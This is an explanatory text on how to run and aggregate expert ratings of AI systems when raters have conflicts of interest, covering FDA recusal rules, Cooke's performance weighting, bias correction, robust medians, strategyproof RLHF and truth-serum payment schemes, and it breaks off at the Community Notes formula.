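The last question addresses a gap in the FDA's rules. According to *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026), the agency has focused less on committee members from advocacy groups that drug companies support than on conflicts among its scientists.

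The organiser should check the answers against public records where it can, because people leave things out. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* found that 135 of the 254 people who wrote 45 Danish guidelines had conflicts, but only one guideline included a statement about them. Two people should read each form to reduce the risk that one person's oversight puts a conflicted rater on the panel, as happened in Canada.

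A rater should not judge an output if it comes from a company that pays her or from that company's direct competitor, or if it recommends something she sells. The same applies if she helped make the system or wrote the standard for judging it. The rule should cover ties to competitors even though the FDA data don't show that these ties push votes in the expected direction. Staff can still judge their employer's model, but the organiser should report their answers separately.

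Raters should not have to recuse themselves just because they sell a service that the system could replace, since that rule would exclude nearly everyone in the profession. Blinding and randomised labels are better ways to handle a stake that the whole profession shares.

### When nobody is disinterested

An organiser should approach retired specialists, academics and experts from other countries before concluding that a field has no disinterested experts. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of 16 FDA committees kept the share of appearances by conflicted voters at or below 20 percent, while the anaesthetics committee reached 51 percent. They take this as evidence that committees can avoid conflicts if they try hard enough. But company money may be more common in some specialties, so the anaesthetics committee might not have been able to match the lower rates.

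If that fails, generalists can decide on the basis of checkable evidence from the conflicted specialists, preferably ones with opposing stakes.

As a last resort, an expert with a conflict can be allowed to take part under an exception. US law generally bars advisers from matters that affect their finances, but the FDA can grant a waiver if the need for someone's expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict, or if the interest is too small to matter. It has to publish the interest and its reason for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, counted 496 invitations to 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids. These led to 15 recusals and one waiver, for a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. The cancer drugs committee received 24 waivers over a similar period, so the need for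 exceptions varies greatly between fields.

GAO also found that the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it judges financial conflicts in 2019 and still had not replaced it. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether a waiver reflects a real shortage of experts. An organiser of AI ratings should write its criteria before it recruits anyone, and publish the results with and without the raters it exempted. AI evaluators should also disclose their own ties, as METR did when it described the terms of its review of Anthropic's work.

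### Ten specialists, six with conflicts

Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether an AI system writes acceptable treatment plans for a rare metabolic disease. Only ten specialists in the country treat it. The test has 120 plans, of which 40 recommend drug X, 40 recommend drug Y for a different complication, and 40 recommend neither.

Four of the ten specialists have no relevant ties. Two advise the maker of drug X, one advises the maker of drug Y and one led the main trial of Y, so these four have a stake only in the plans that recommend their drug. The other two have a stake in every plan, because one helped to build the AI system and the other owns shares in a rival AI company.

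| Invented example: raters per plan | Drug X plans | Drug Y plans | Other plans | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten rate everything | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,200 |
| Raters sit out plans that affect them | 6 | 6 | 8 | 800 |
| All six conflicted specialists leave | 4 | 4 | 4 | 480 |

The hospital group keeps two thirds of the possible ratings if specialists recuse themselves from particular plans, and 40 percent if it excludes them entirely. It chooses recusal and asks the recused specialists for written advice.

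Under rules set beforehand, at least 26 of the 40 drug X plans must be acceptable, and a plan is acceptable if four of its six raters approve it. The raters approve 24. The two advisers to X's maker then read the 16 rejected plans and object to several of the rejections, citing for four of the plans a dosing study that the raters didn't know about. The raters check the study and change their minds about those four, which raises the total to 28 and means drug X passes.

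But so far the hospital group has heard only from people who gain when a plan recommending X succeeds, so it asks the specialist with shares in the rival AI company to look for faults in all 28 approved plans. She finds three that overlook a dangerous drug interaction, and the raters confirm this. That leaves a final total of 25 approved plans, one short of the standard.

Neither side voted, and both found things that the six raters had missed. If the group had taken advice only from the first side, it would have passed the system with three dangerous plans still on the approved list. The group should publish the totals of 24, 28 and 25 along with the reasons for each change. The three dangerous plans need fixing whatever the total. A result of 25 out of 40 has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the group would need to test many more plans to know whether the system usually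 meets the standard.

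## Weighting raters by how well calibrated they are

The hospital group in the last example gave each of its six raters an equal vote, although some were probably better judges than others. Raters can be wrong without having a stake, as METR's programmers were about how much time AI saved them. An organiser can test raters on seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn, and give more weight to those who do well. This performance weighting is good at detecting overconfidence but worse at detecting bias from a stake, because a rater can answer the seed questions honestly and slant only the answers she cares about.

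### Cooke's classical model

The most thoroughly tested method of weighting raters by calibration is the "classical model", which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. Analysts have used it to estimate volcanic hazards, the risks of nuclear accidents and sea-level rise from melting ice sheets.

Experts first answer seed questions from their own field. For example, an expert might estimate in how many of 200 closed inheritance-tax cases an AI assistant's advice agreed with the ruling. She gives three numbers, such as 90, 130 and 160, as her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. This means she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the true number is 90 or less, a 50 percent chance that it is 130 or less and a 95 percent chance that it is 160 or less.

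The three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth falls in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time, which over 20 seed questions means 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the distance from this ideal as

G = 2N × the sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s / p)

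where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a range and p is the share that should have. An empty range adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a G at least this large by chance, which comes from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| True answers in each range, out of 20 | G | Calibration score |
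|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 (perfect fit) | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 (overconfident) | 12.4 | 0.006 |
| 0, 6, 12, 2 (estimates lean low) | 4.8 | 0.19 |

For the overconfident expert, G is 40 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)], or about 12.4. Eight of the 20 true answers fell outside the expert's limits, when only two should have.

An expert could avoid such misses by giving uselessly wide limits, so the model also scores information. For each question, the analyst sets a scale that just covers every expert's numbers and the true value, plus a margin. If r is the fraction of the scale that a range covers, the information score is the sum of p × ln(p / r) over the four ranges, averaged over all questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who always answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who always answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

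An expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst usually picks the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions. Suppose the cautious expert is perfectly calibrated, while the true answers fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 times in the bolder expert's four ranges. The products of their two scores are 0.23 and 0.007, so the cautious expert gets 97 percent of the weight even without a cut-off.

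The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their percentiles instead can produce a range that every expert considers very unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90 percent range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6.

### Does weighting improve a panel's answers?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, with panels of 4 to 21 experts. They calculated the weights from about 80 percent of the seed questions and tested the panel on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

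The test scored panels by multiplying calibration by information, and the weighted panels' gain came entirely from information. Their answers were about twice as informative as the equally weighted panels', but their calibration score was only about three quarters as high. That trade-off may suit someone choosing between two investments, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to release may prefer the equally weighted panels' wider ranges.

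An update by Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, covered 49 studies and 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies. It also checked single best estimates, which the method isn't designed to improve. Averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did. The paper reports this as a 65 percent reduction, but it is 39 percent. Most of the reduction came from asking experts for ranges and combining them as distributions, since doing this with equal weights gave errors only about 1.13 times as large as performance weighting did.

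Clemen (2008) asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* whether weights that suit the seed questions also work on other questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance.

Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants* that this test is unfair to performance weights, because removing a question helps the experts who got it wrong. For example, suppose one expert gives a coin a 0.8 probability of landing heads, another gives it 0.2, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Their records are equally good, so weights based on likelihood are equal and the panel correctly gives heads a probability of 0.5. If one tail is removed, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the panel gives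 tails a probability of only 0.32 when it has to predict the missing toss. Removing a head likewise lowers the panel's probability of heads to 0.32.

Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. He put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the figure for 21 out of 26. The figure for 20 is about 0.005, and it assumes that the two comparisons from each panel are independent, which they aren't. His reply to Clemen is still convincing, because an organiser, like Cooke in his test, calculates one set of weights and then uses it on many new questions.

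Cooke has a stake in these results, since he invented the method and co-wrote most of the favourable evidence. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons judged the method by its own score, on the same questions that had set the weights. Later studies used separate questions to test the weights, but most still judged the method by its own score. Other researchers' results are mixed. Lin and Cheng found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights across 40 studies, although Colson and Cooke report large discrepancies between their figures and those from the standard software. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), which covered COVID-19 in the United States, whether performance weights improved people's forecasts depended on how the team filled in missing forecasts. In *Reconciliation of expert priors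 for quantities and events* (2023), equal weights beat each of the 11 individual experts, and a Bayesian statistical model beat equal weights.

Better evidence that experts really differ comes from Cooke and his co-authors, who shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, a thousand times per study. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration should have exceeded 95 percent of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This rules out random lapses on individual questions as the explanation. An expert may still have been tired for the whole session, so an organiser should retest raters on another day.

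### Choosing experts by reputation instead

Seed questions are hard to write, so an organiser may prefer to rely on the most respected people in the field. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether status predicts performance among 123 experts in medicine, ecology and biosecurity at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. The experts rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do, on a scale from 0 to 10, then answered five to ten factual questions.

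Workshop participants agreed closely about who would do well. Self-rankings and peer rankings had a correlation of 0.85, even though people in some groups had heard only a minute's introduction. But peer ranking did not significantly predict accuracy in any of the workshops, though the groups were small enough that a moderate relationship could have gone undetected in each. When the six workshops are pooled, higher status and greater accuracy have a correlation of about 0.2, just short of statistical significance. Status may be slightly informative, but it would account for only about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy. Discussion helped more, and improved average accuracy in every workshop.

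### Related questions and one dominant expert

The calibration formula assumes that seed questions are independent. Suppose a change in the law overturned ten of the rulings in a tax test. Every adviser who failed to foresee the change would miss all ten, so one surprise would make a good adviser look badly calibrated.

In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions in three studies of conflict and the economy carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although the estimates depended on how he modelled the connections between questions. In his most extreme simulations, 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 under the standard formula. Seed questions for AI raters should therefore come from different tasks, periods and systems.

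All raters should also get the same seed questions, because almost everyone gets certain questions wrong. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) found that the choice of question explained 55 percent of the variation in where the true answers fell within 20 ice-sheet experts' distributions, while the choice of expert explained less than 2 percent. The experts often missed in the same direction on the same question, and weighting them differently can't remove an error they all make.

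The cut-off can also give one rater almost all the weight. In the study of political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who had answered every seed question had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the standard procedure gave one of them 98 percent of the weight. In his simulated panels of eight experts, one or two also received almost all the weight. On new questions, performance weights did little or no better than equal weights with the cut-off, but their error was 13 to 19 percent lower than that of equal weights without it. An organiser worried about raters' stakes has a further reason to drop the cut-off or cap each rater's share, since the dominant expert may be an interested party.

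### What neutral seed questions can't detect

Suppose five lawyers estimate what percentage of an AI system's contracts meet professional standards. All five believe the answer is 70, but one of them sells contracts and reports 50. With equal weights, the average estimate is 66. But she also did best on seed questions about old court cases, which had nothing to do with AI, and so earned 60 percent of the weight. The weighted average is 58. Rewarding her for accurate, honest seed answers tripled the effect of her dishonest estimate, from 4 points to 12.

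Seed questions have to resemble the questions that matter. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* recounts Cooke and Goossens's finding that teachers at a technical college beat their students on technical questions but not on general knowledge. Skill in one area doesn't guarantee skill in another, and there is even less reason to expect a rater who is honest about old court cases to be honest about a competitor.

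The lawyer's seed questions should therefore include some whose answers could help or hurt her. Using an unpublished review to which it knows the answers, the organiser could ask how many of 50 leases drafted by an earlier AI system contained an unenforceable clause, and how many of 50 drafted by junior lawyers did. If she overestimates the AI's failures by six leases and the junior lawyers' by one, she is biased against the AI by five. If retired lawyers are biased the same way by two, her stake is the most likely reason for the other three. The organiser needs many such pairs, some in which the AI did well and some in which it did badly, so that it doesn't mistake general pessimism for self-interest.

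It should also check the direction of her errors, not just her calibration score. The expert in the earlier table whose estimates leaned low was too low on 14 of 20 questions and still scored 0.19. In Calleo's simulations with 30 independent seed questions, 54 percent of experts with a bias of half a standard deviation scored below 0.05, as did 17 percent of those with a bias of a quarter of a standard deviation. Under the same assumptions, a simple test of whether an expert's average error differs from zero would detect about 78 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second, so it would still usually miss the smaller bias.

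Some alternatives to Cooke's score are worse for this purpose. Nane and Cooke tested a version of the continuous ranked probability score, a popular measure, that treats errors above and below the middle estimate alike. It gives an expert whose estimates are always slightly too low the same score as one whose estimates are too low half the time and too high the other half, so it can't detect the one-sided error that a stake usually produces.

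### Hiding the seed questions

A rater who recognises a seed question can answer it honestly and slant her answers to the rest. Burgman and colleagues took their questions from experimental results before publication and from regulatory databases. Cooke and his co-authors also recommend looking for unpublished experiments and having a specialist in the field on the team. A rater also can't get unpublished answers from a chatbot.

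Seed questions should have the same format and length as the other questions and appear in random positions. The organiser should use each one for only a short time, since raters talk to one another. Individual results should be held back until the work is finished, because a rater who gets feedback on a particular item learns that it was a test. If most pairs of answers are close calls, a pair in which one answer has a glaring error will stand out, so some planted errors should be subtle.

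Even if raters can't tell seed questions from real ones, honesty isn't necessarily their best strategy. Suppose a rater would get 20 percent of the weight for answering honestly, and the organiser lowers that share as her answers to both seed and real questions move further from the truth.

| Invented example: points of shading | Her weight | Movement of the panel's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
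| 5 | 16% | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 10% | 1.0 point |
| 20 | 4% | 0.8 points |

If she only wants to move the result, she shades her answers by 10 points and accepts the loss of half her weight. The penalty limits how far she shades, but any shading still gains her more than honesty does. Her incentive is even stronger if one question, such as whether to release a competing product, matters more to her than all the others together, because she can answer the other 99 honestly and shade only that one.

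Clemen also asked whether the method rewards honesty on each question. Cooke's cut-off rule is partly meant to discourage experts from tilting their answers, and in the long run an expert gets the best expected score by reporting her true beliefs. But this incentive applies only to the seed questions, and only to her average over many of them. Cooke answered that rewarding honesty on individual questions and producing a good combined answer are different goals. An organiser with interested raters needs both, so it has to combine weighting with a voting rule that limits how much a dishonest answer can change the result.

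### Known answers in preference data

A developer can still test raters who compare pairs of AI answers, even though they don't give percentiles, by mixing in pairs for which it knows the better answer. For example, two tax answers might be identical except that one uses last year's rate. The share of these pairs that a rater judges correctly measures her care and knowledge.

Most real pairs have no known answer, so developers often have an expert check some of a rater's choices. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many checks it takes to tell good raters from poor ones. In its model, a rater judges some items carefully and chooses at random on the rest. On three of four preference datasets, even the best possible test needed 100 to 500 items per rater to separate the two groups with reasonable reliability, because so many pairs were close calls. The fourth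 dataset needed far fewer because its pairs had clearer differences.

Liu and colleagues suggest showing raters some pairs twice. If a careful rater would repeat her choice 95 percent of the time, and one who chooses at random would do so 50 percent of the time, then a rater who repeats her choice 86 percent of the time is careful on about 80 percent of items, since 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. This method doesn't require an expert, and it doesn't penalise a rater for unusual tastes. For the same reason, it can't detect a rater's stake in the outcome. A translator who always rejects the machine's version will be perfectly consistent, and would earn the full bonus that the paper proposes paying for consistency.

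### Estimating each rater's error rates

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate raters' errors without knowing the right answers. The method starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority's verdict on each item. It compares each rater's verdicts with that guess to estimate how often she approves good items and how often she approves bad ones. It then uses these rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

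Suppose half of all answers are good. A lenient rater approves 95 percent of the good ones and 60 percent of the bad ones, while a harsh rater approves 60 percent of the good ones and 5 percent of the bad ones. The lenient rater's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The harsh rater's approval multiplies them by 0.60/0.05, or 12. If the raters' errors are independent, an answer has a 95 percent chance of being good when both approve, 60 percent when only the harsh rater does, and 40 percent when only the lenient rater does. A majority vote would treat the last two cases as ties.

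This method makes good use of a harsh specialist, whose approval is strong evidence even if her rejections are weaker evidence. But it assumes that raters make independent errors. If seven of ten translators reject whatever sounds like a machine, the method will probably treat their verdicts as the truth and score the other three as too lenient. Adding items with known answers, and keeping those answers fixed during the calculation, can reveal when the minority is right.

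### Subtracting a preference for one source

When raters give scores, a developer can estimate each rater's leniency separately from her preference for a source, then subtract the preference. Suppose a translator scores hidden human and machine translations that independent checks have found equally good. She gives the human ones 74 on average and the machine ones 66, so her estimated preference for machine translations is −8. If she later gives a new machine translation 62, the developer subtracts −8 and records 70.

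The developer needs many items to estimate her preference precisely. If her scores for equally good work have a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 translations of each kind give a standard error of about 3 points, so her true preference could be from about −2 to −14. The developer can reduce the risk of overcorrecting by moving each rater's estimate part of the way towards the average for similar raters.

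The same correction works for pairwise comparisons on the log-odds scale that reward models use. If she picks the human version in 60 percent of pairs where both versions are equally good, her preference for it is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If she picks it in 70 percent of new pairs, the raw gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Subtracting 0.41 leaves 0.44, which corresponds to choosing the human version 61 percent of the time.

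Without items of known quality, the developer can estimate only how raters differ from one another. If three translators all mark machine translations down, the developer's software can't detect that shared bias when it assumes their preferences average zero, as such software often must.

| Invented example | Truth | Estimate without known items |
|---|---|---|
| First translator's preference | −12 | −2 |
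| Second translator's preference | −10 | 0 |
| Third translator's preference | −8 | +2 |
| Average quality of the machine's work | 70 | 60 |

Both columns predict the same scores. Raising every preference by 10 and lowering the quality of all machine work by 10 leaves the scores unchanged, so more ratings from these translators won't help. That shift would even make the third translator appear to favour the machine. The developer needs evidence from outside the group, such as independently checked translations. Swapping labels at random can also help, but it won't reveal a dislike of the machine's style.

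### Changing weights over time

A developer that collects ratings for months can update raters' weights as the correct answers become known. Hao and Duan (2024) designed a method for handling raters who misreport their preferences to pull the combined result towards what they want. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the system starts without information about which rater is most accurate and learns this through repeated interactions. The goal is to limit the total loss from not having this information at the start.

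A simpler rule that illustrates the idea cuts a rater's current weight by 10 percent each time she gets a checked item wrong. Two raters start with equal weight, and one is wrong 20 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. After 50 checked items, they would typically have 10 and 20 errors, and the better rater would have 74 percent of their combined weight. After 200 items, she would have more than 98 percent.

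Updating the weights gives raters a reason to protect their influence only if they expect to use it again. The screenwriter whose projects each ended without warning had little future influence to protect. A patient rater can also build up her weight on routine items and use it on one that matters. If she lied about whether to release a rival's product, the simple rule would reduce her weight by a tenth, and only after somebody discovered the truth. The developer can reduce this risk by capping each rater's weight, checking important answers more often, and keeping the original ratings so that it can recalculate the result if a rating turns out to be false.

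## Combining ratings so that interested raters cannot steer the result

Performance weights can't stop raters from lying about the one result they care about. So an organiser also needs to combine ratings in a way that limits how far one person, or a group with the same stake, can move the result.

### Means, trimmed means and medians

The simplest protection is to replace the mean with the median (the middle rating) or with a trimmed mean, which in this table is the average after dropping the highest and lowest ratings.

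| Invented example: five ratings | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 6, 7 (all honest) | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 4, 5, 5, 6, 10 (one rater says 10 instead of 7) | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 5, 8, 8 (5 is right, two raters share a stake) | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 8, 8, 8 (5 is right, three raters share a stake) | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8 |

The median does best when the raters with a stake are a minority and worst when they are a majority.

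A rater who wants a score of 7 when the median is 5 gains nothing by saying 10, because her rating is already above the median. She could change the median only by rating below it, which would move it away from the score she wants. The trimmed mean is easier to exploit. If the rater who would have said 6 says 10 instead, the rule drops the 10 and keeps the 7 that it would have dropped, so the result rises from 5.3 to 5.7.

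The median removes the reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't make people report what they believe. Suppose a rater thinks an output deserves 5 but wants it to get 8, and the others say 4, 5, 6 and 7. Reporting 8 instead of 5 raises the median from 5 to 6. She can move the result only as far as the next person's rating, but that may be enough to pass a threshold.

This protection makes the result somewhat less precise. In a large panel whose errors follow a normal distribution, the median has about 1.57 times the variance of the mean, so it takes about 57 percent more raters to get the same precision. The organiser accepts this extra noise to reduce the effect of a minority's bias. None of these rules removes a bias that all the raters share.

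The median of yes-or-no ratings is the majority vote, which discards the size of the minority. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that training on every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than training on majority verdicts. Some of the benefit may have come from more data, since each item had about three ratings but only one majority verdict.

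### Why comparisons are open to manipulation

A standard reward model pools all raters' pairwise choices. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the model ranks the answers by the share of comparisons they win, which is equivalent to an election method called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that ranking answers this way gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

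Suppose three of five raters think answer B is best, A second and C worst, while the other two put A first, B second and C last. If everyone is honest, B wins 80 percent of its comparisons, A wins 70 percent and C wins none. If the two who prefer A report their opinion of A honestly but claim that C is better than B, B's share falls to 60 percent and A comes first.

### Strategyproof training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who misreport in order to change how the trained model behaves. They assumed a rater values an answer as a weighted sum of its features, where each weight reflects how much she cares about that feature. The methods they examined estimate each rater's weights, then look for the behaviour that suits the whole group.

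In a concrete version of one of their two-rater examples, one rater cares only about brevity and the other only about caveats. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on caveats. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total value of 1 against 0.75. But if the first rater pretends to dislike caveats as much as the second likes them, their weights for caveats cancel out and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first rater then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets 0 instead of 0.5.

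In the worst case, one strategic rater can do almost unlimited damage. For example, an answer might be nearly worthless to everyone but slightly useful to her, and have a lot of some feature that nobody values, such as decorative formatting. If she pretends to care intensely about that feature, the method picks this answer over one that everyone else wants.

This works only if her pretended preference outweighs all the others. It can, because these methods estimate the strength of a preference from how consistently a rater chooses. Someone who picks the same kind of answer 99 percent of the time has log-odds of 4.6, while someone who picks it 60 percent of the time has 0.41. If a developer averages the raters' estimated weights, the first person has as much influence as 11 of the second. An ordinary reward model, which pools the choices themselves, is harder to ruin this way because each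 rater supplies only part of the data.

Making the method fully strategyproof severely limits how it can combine ratings. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections, shows that when at least three options can win, the only strategyproof voting rule is to let one fixed voter decide. Rules that involve chance can also pick the decider by lottery or choose between two options fixed in advance.

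Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, and all ten value an eleventh answer at 0.99. The eleventh answer is worth 9.9 in total, but if one rater decides, she will choose her own favourite, worth about 1 in total. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers will usually leave out the eleventh too. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, however much data it has. Letting one rater decide does much less harm when raters mostly agree.

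### The pessimistic median

The limit no longer applies if the model can adjust each feature of its answers independently. The developer then has a separate decision to make about each feature, which is whether to have more of it or less, and a median is strategyproof for decisions of that kind. Kleine Buening and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm with these steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone.
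2. Put a margin of error around the estimates.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, and repeat this for every combination of weights within the margins. This gives a range of possible medians.
4. For each way the model could behave, calculate its value under the least favourable medians in the range.
5. Choose the behaviour for which this worst-case value is highest.

The last two steps keep the model from favoring an answer that looks good only because of an estimation error. Such errors also make the method only approximately strategyproof. The most a rater can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes, so making four times as many comparisons halves the possible gain.

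The model's shortfall from the best possible average value is of the order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. Doubling the panel without increasing the second term requires four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

The first term also depends on the median of a large panel being close to the average, which it may not be when tastes are lopsided. Suppose 60 of 100 raters mildly dislike caveats, with a weight of −1, and 40 strongly want them, with a weight of +2. Adding caveats would increase the total value because the average weight is +0.2, but the method removes them because the median is −1. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change this.

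### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The assumption that raters add up weighted features is reasonable, since a typical reward model calculates its score as a weighted sum of features inside a neural network. But a model can have thousands of features, and InstructGPT's 40 contractors ranked outputs for only about 800 prompts each, far too few to estimate thousands of weights for every contractor. A developer could instead use ten named features, such as length and the number of caveats, but would lose anything those ten don't capture.

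The assumption that a model can adjust every feature independently is less realistic. An answer can't be as short as possible and contain every caveat. When features conflict like this, raters can manipulate the median again. Suppose the model must choose between a short answer and one with caveats. Dora gives brevity a weight of 1 and caveats a weight of 2, Emil gives them 3 and 1, and Faye gives them 4 and 4. The medians are 3 for brevity and 2 for caveats, so the short answer wins. If Dora raises her weight for caveats to 4, their median becomes 4 and she gets the answer she prefers.

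A more basic difficulty is that the method treats raters as people with preferences to satisfy, and measures success by their average satisfaction. This makes sense if the raters represent the model's users and the question is how formal its tone should be. But translators who judge whether a translation is accurate are estimating a fact. If one of them wants the machine to fail, the developer has no reason to satisfy that wish. Yet under the method's definition, her vote against an accurate machine translation is honest, because she prefers that it lose.

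On factual questions, an ordinary median of ratings is therefore often better than strategyproof training. The 1/k limit also matters less there, because it comes from raters wanting different things. If most of the panel report what they believe, the median will be within the range of their honest estimates, whatever the others report.

### Paying for honesty without known answers

Another approach is to pay raters in a way that makes honesty profitable. Economists have designed payment schemes for questions with no known answer, called peer prediction, that score each person's report against other people's. The best known is Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which is designed to remove the advantage of giving the most popular answer (*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, 2004).

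Suppose 100 lawyers say whether they would send an AI-drafted contract to a client, and also predict what share of the panel will say yes. Each answer then earns

score = ln(share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. If 40 percent say yes and the average prediction was 25 percent, each yes earns ln(40/25), or 0.47. If 60 percent say no and the average prediction was 74 percent, each no earns −0.21. The scheme rewards answers that are more common than people expected.

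This favours honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. A lawyer who would send the contract might guess that 35 percent of her colleagues would too, and expect those who wouldn't send it to guess only 20 percent. She therefore expects the average prediction to be below 35 percent, and thinks yes is the answer most likely to be more common than predicted. A lawyer who wouldn't send the contract can reason the same way about no.

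The proof assumes that the panel is large, that the other raters are honest, and that people with the same opinion make the same predictions. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested whether the truth serum works when those conditions don't hold exactly. They showed 133 people 72 names and terms, 24 of which did not exist, and asked which ones they recognised. In one group, the third of participants with the highest truth-serum scores won $25 each. In the other, everyone was asked to be honest and a random third won $25 each. Some people in each group were also paid 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

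Without the truth serum, the 10-cent payments led people to claim more invented items. With it, people claimed about as many real items as the control group and fewer invented ones, even when they were paid to exaggerate. But the temptation was small, because claiming all 24 invented items paid $2.40, while the prize was worth about $8.33 to the average participant.

Incentives for honesty also seem to work on professionals with something to hide. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in *Measuring the prevalence of questionable research practices with incentives for truth telling*, surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists anonymously about their own conduct. The incentives increased admissions, especially of practices that respondents thought hardest to defend. Few people would falsely confess to bad research, so the extra admissions were probably true.

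A wider review, Lehmann's *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), covered more than 25 such schemes and found only limited and generally weak evidence that they affect honesty. Many are too complicated to explain to participants. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) extended peer prediction to pairwise comparisons, the format most reward models use, but tested it on data about sushi and music, where people have little reason to lie.

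### When the stake is larger than the payment

Peer prediction assumes that raters care about their reports only because of the payment, as *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) states. This assumption fails for interested experts, who also care about the result. Such an expert gains by lying whenever the chance that her lie changes the result, multiplied by what that change is worth to her, exceeds the payment she expects to lose by lying.

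Suppose a translator would lose $20,000 of work if a company adopted an AI system, and lying in her ratings would reduce the chance of adoption by 1 percentage point. The lie is worth $200 to her, so the risk of losing a $50 bonus won't stop her. If the company uses the median rating and her lie changes the chance by only 0.1 percentage points, the lie is worth $20 and the same bonus is enough to deter her. Payments and medians work better together. But a campaigner who cares about a cause may ignore the bonus.

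Raters can also defeat the payments by colluding. Under the simplest scheme, which pays two people when their answers match, ten translators who agree to reject every machine translation would collect every bonus. The truth serum doesn't prevent this. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, each answer scores ln(1), or zero. Because the scheme is zero-sum, the average score is also zero when everyone is honest, so the group loses nothing by colluding.

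An organiser can make collusion harder by recruiting people who don't know one another and comparing each rater with someone who has the opposite stake.

### Counting agreement between opposed camps

If raters have opposing stakes, an organiser can give more credit to the judgements they share. Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, does this on a large scale. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then looks for notes that people with different outlooks consider helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives its central formula as

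predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

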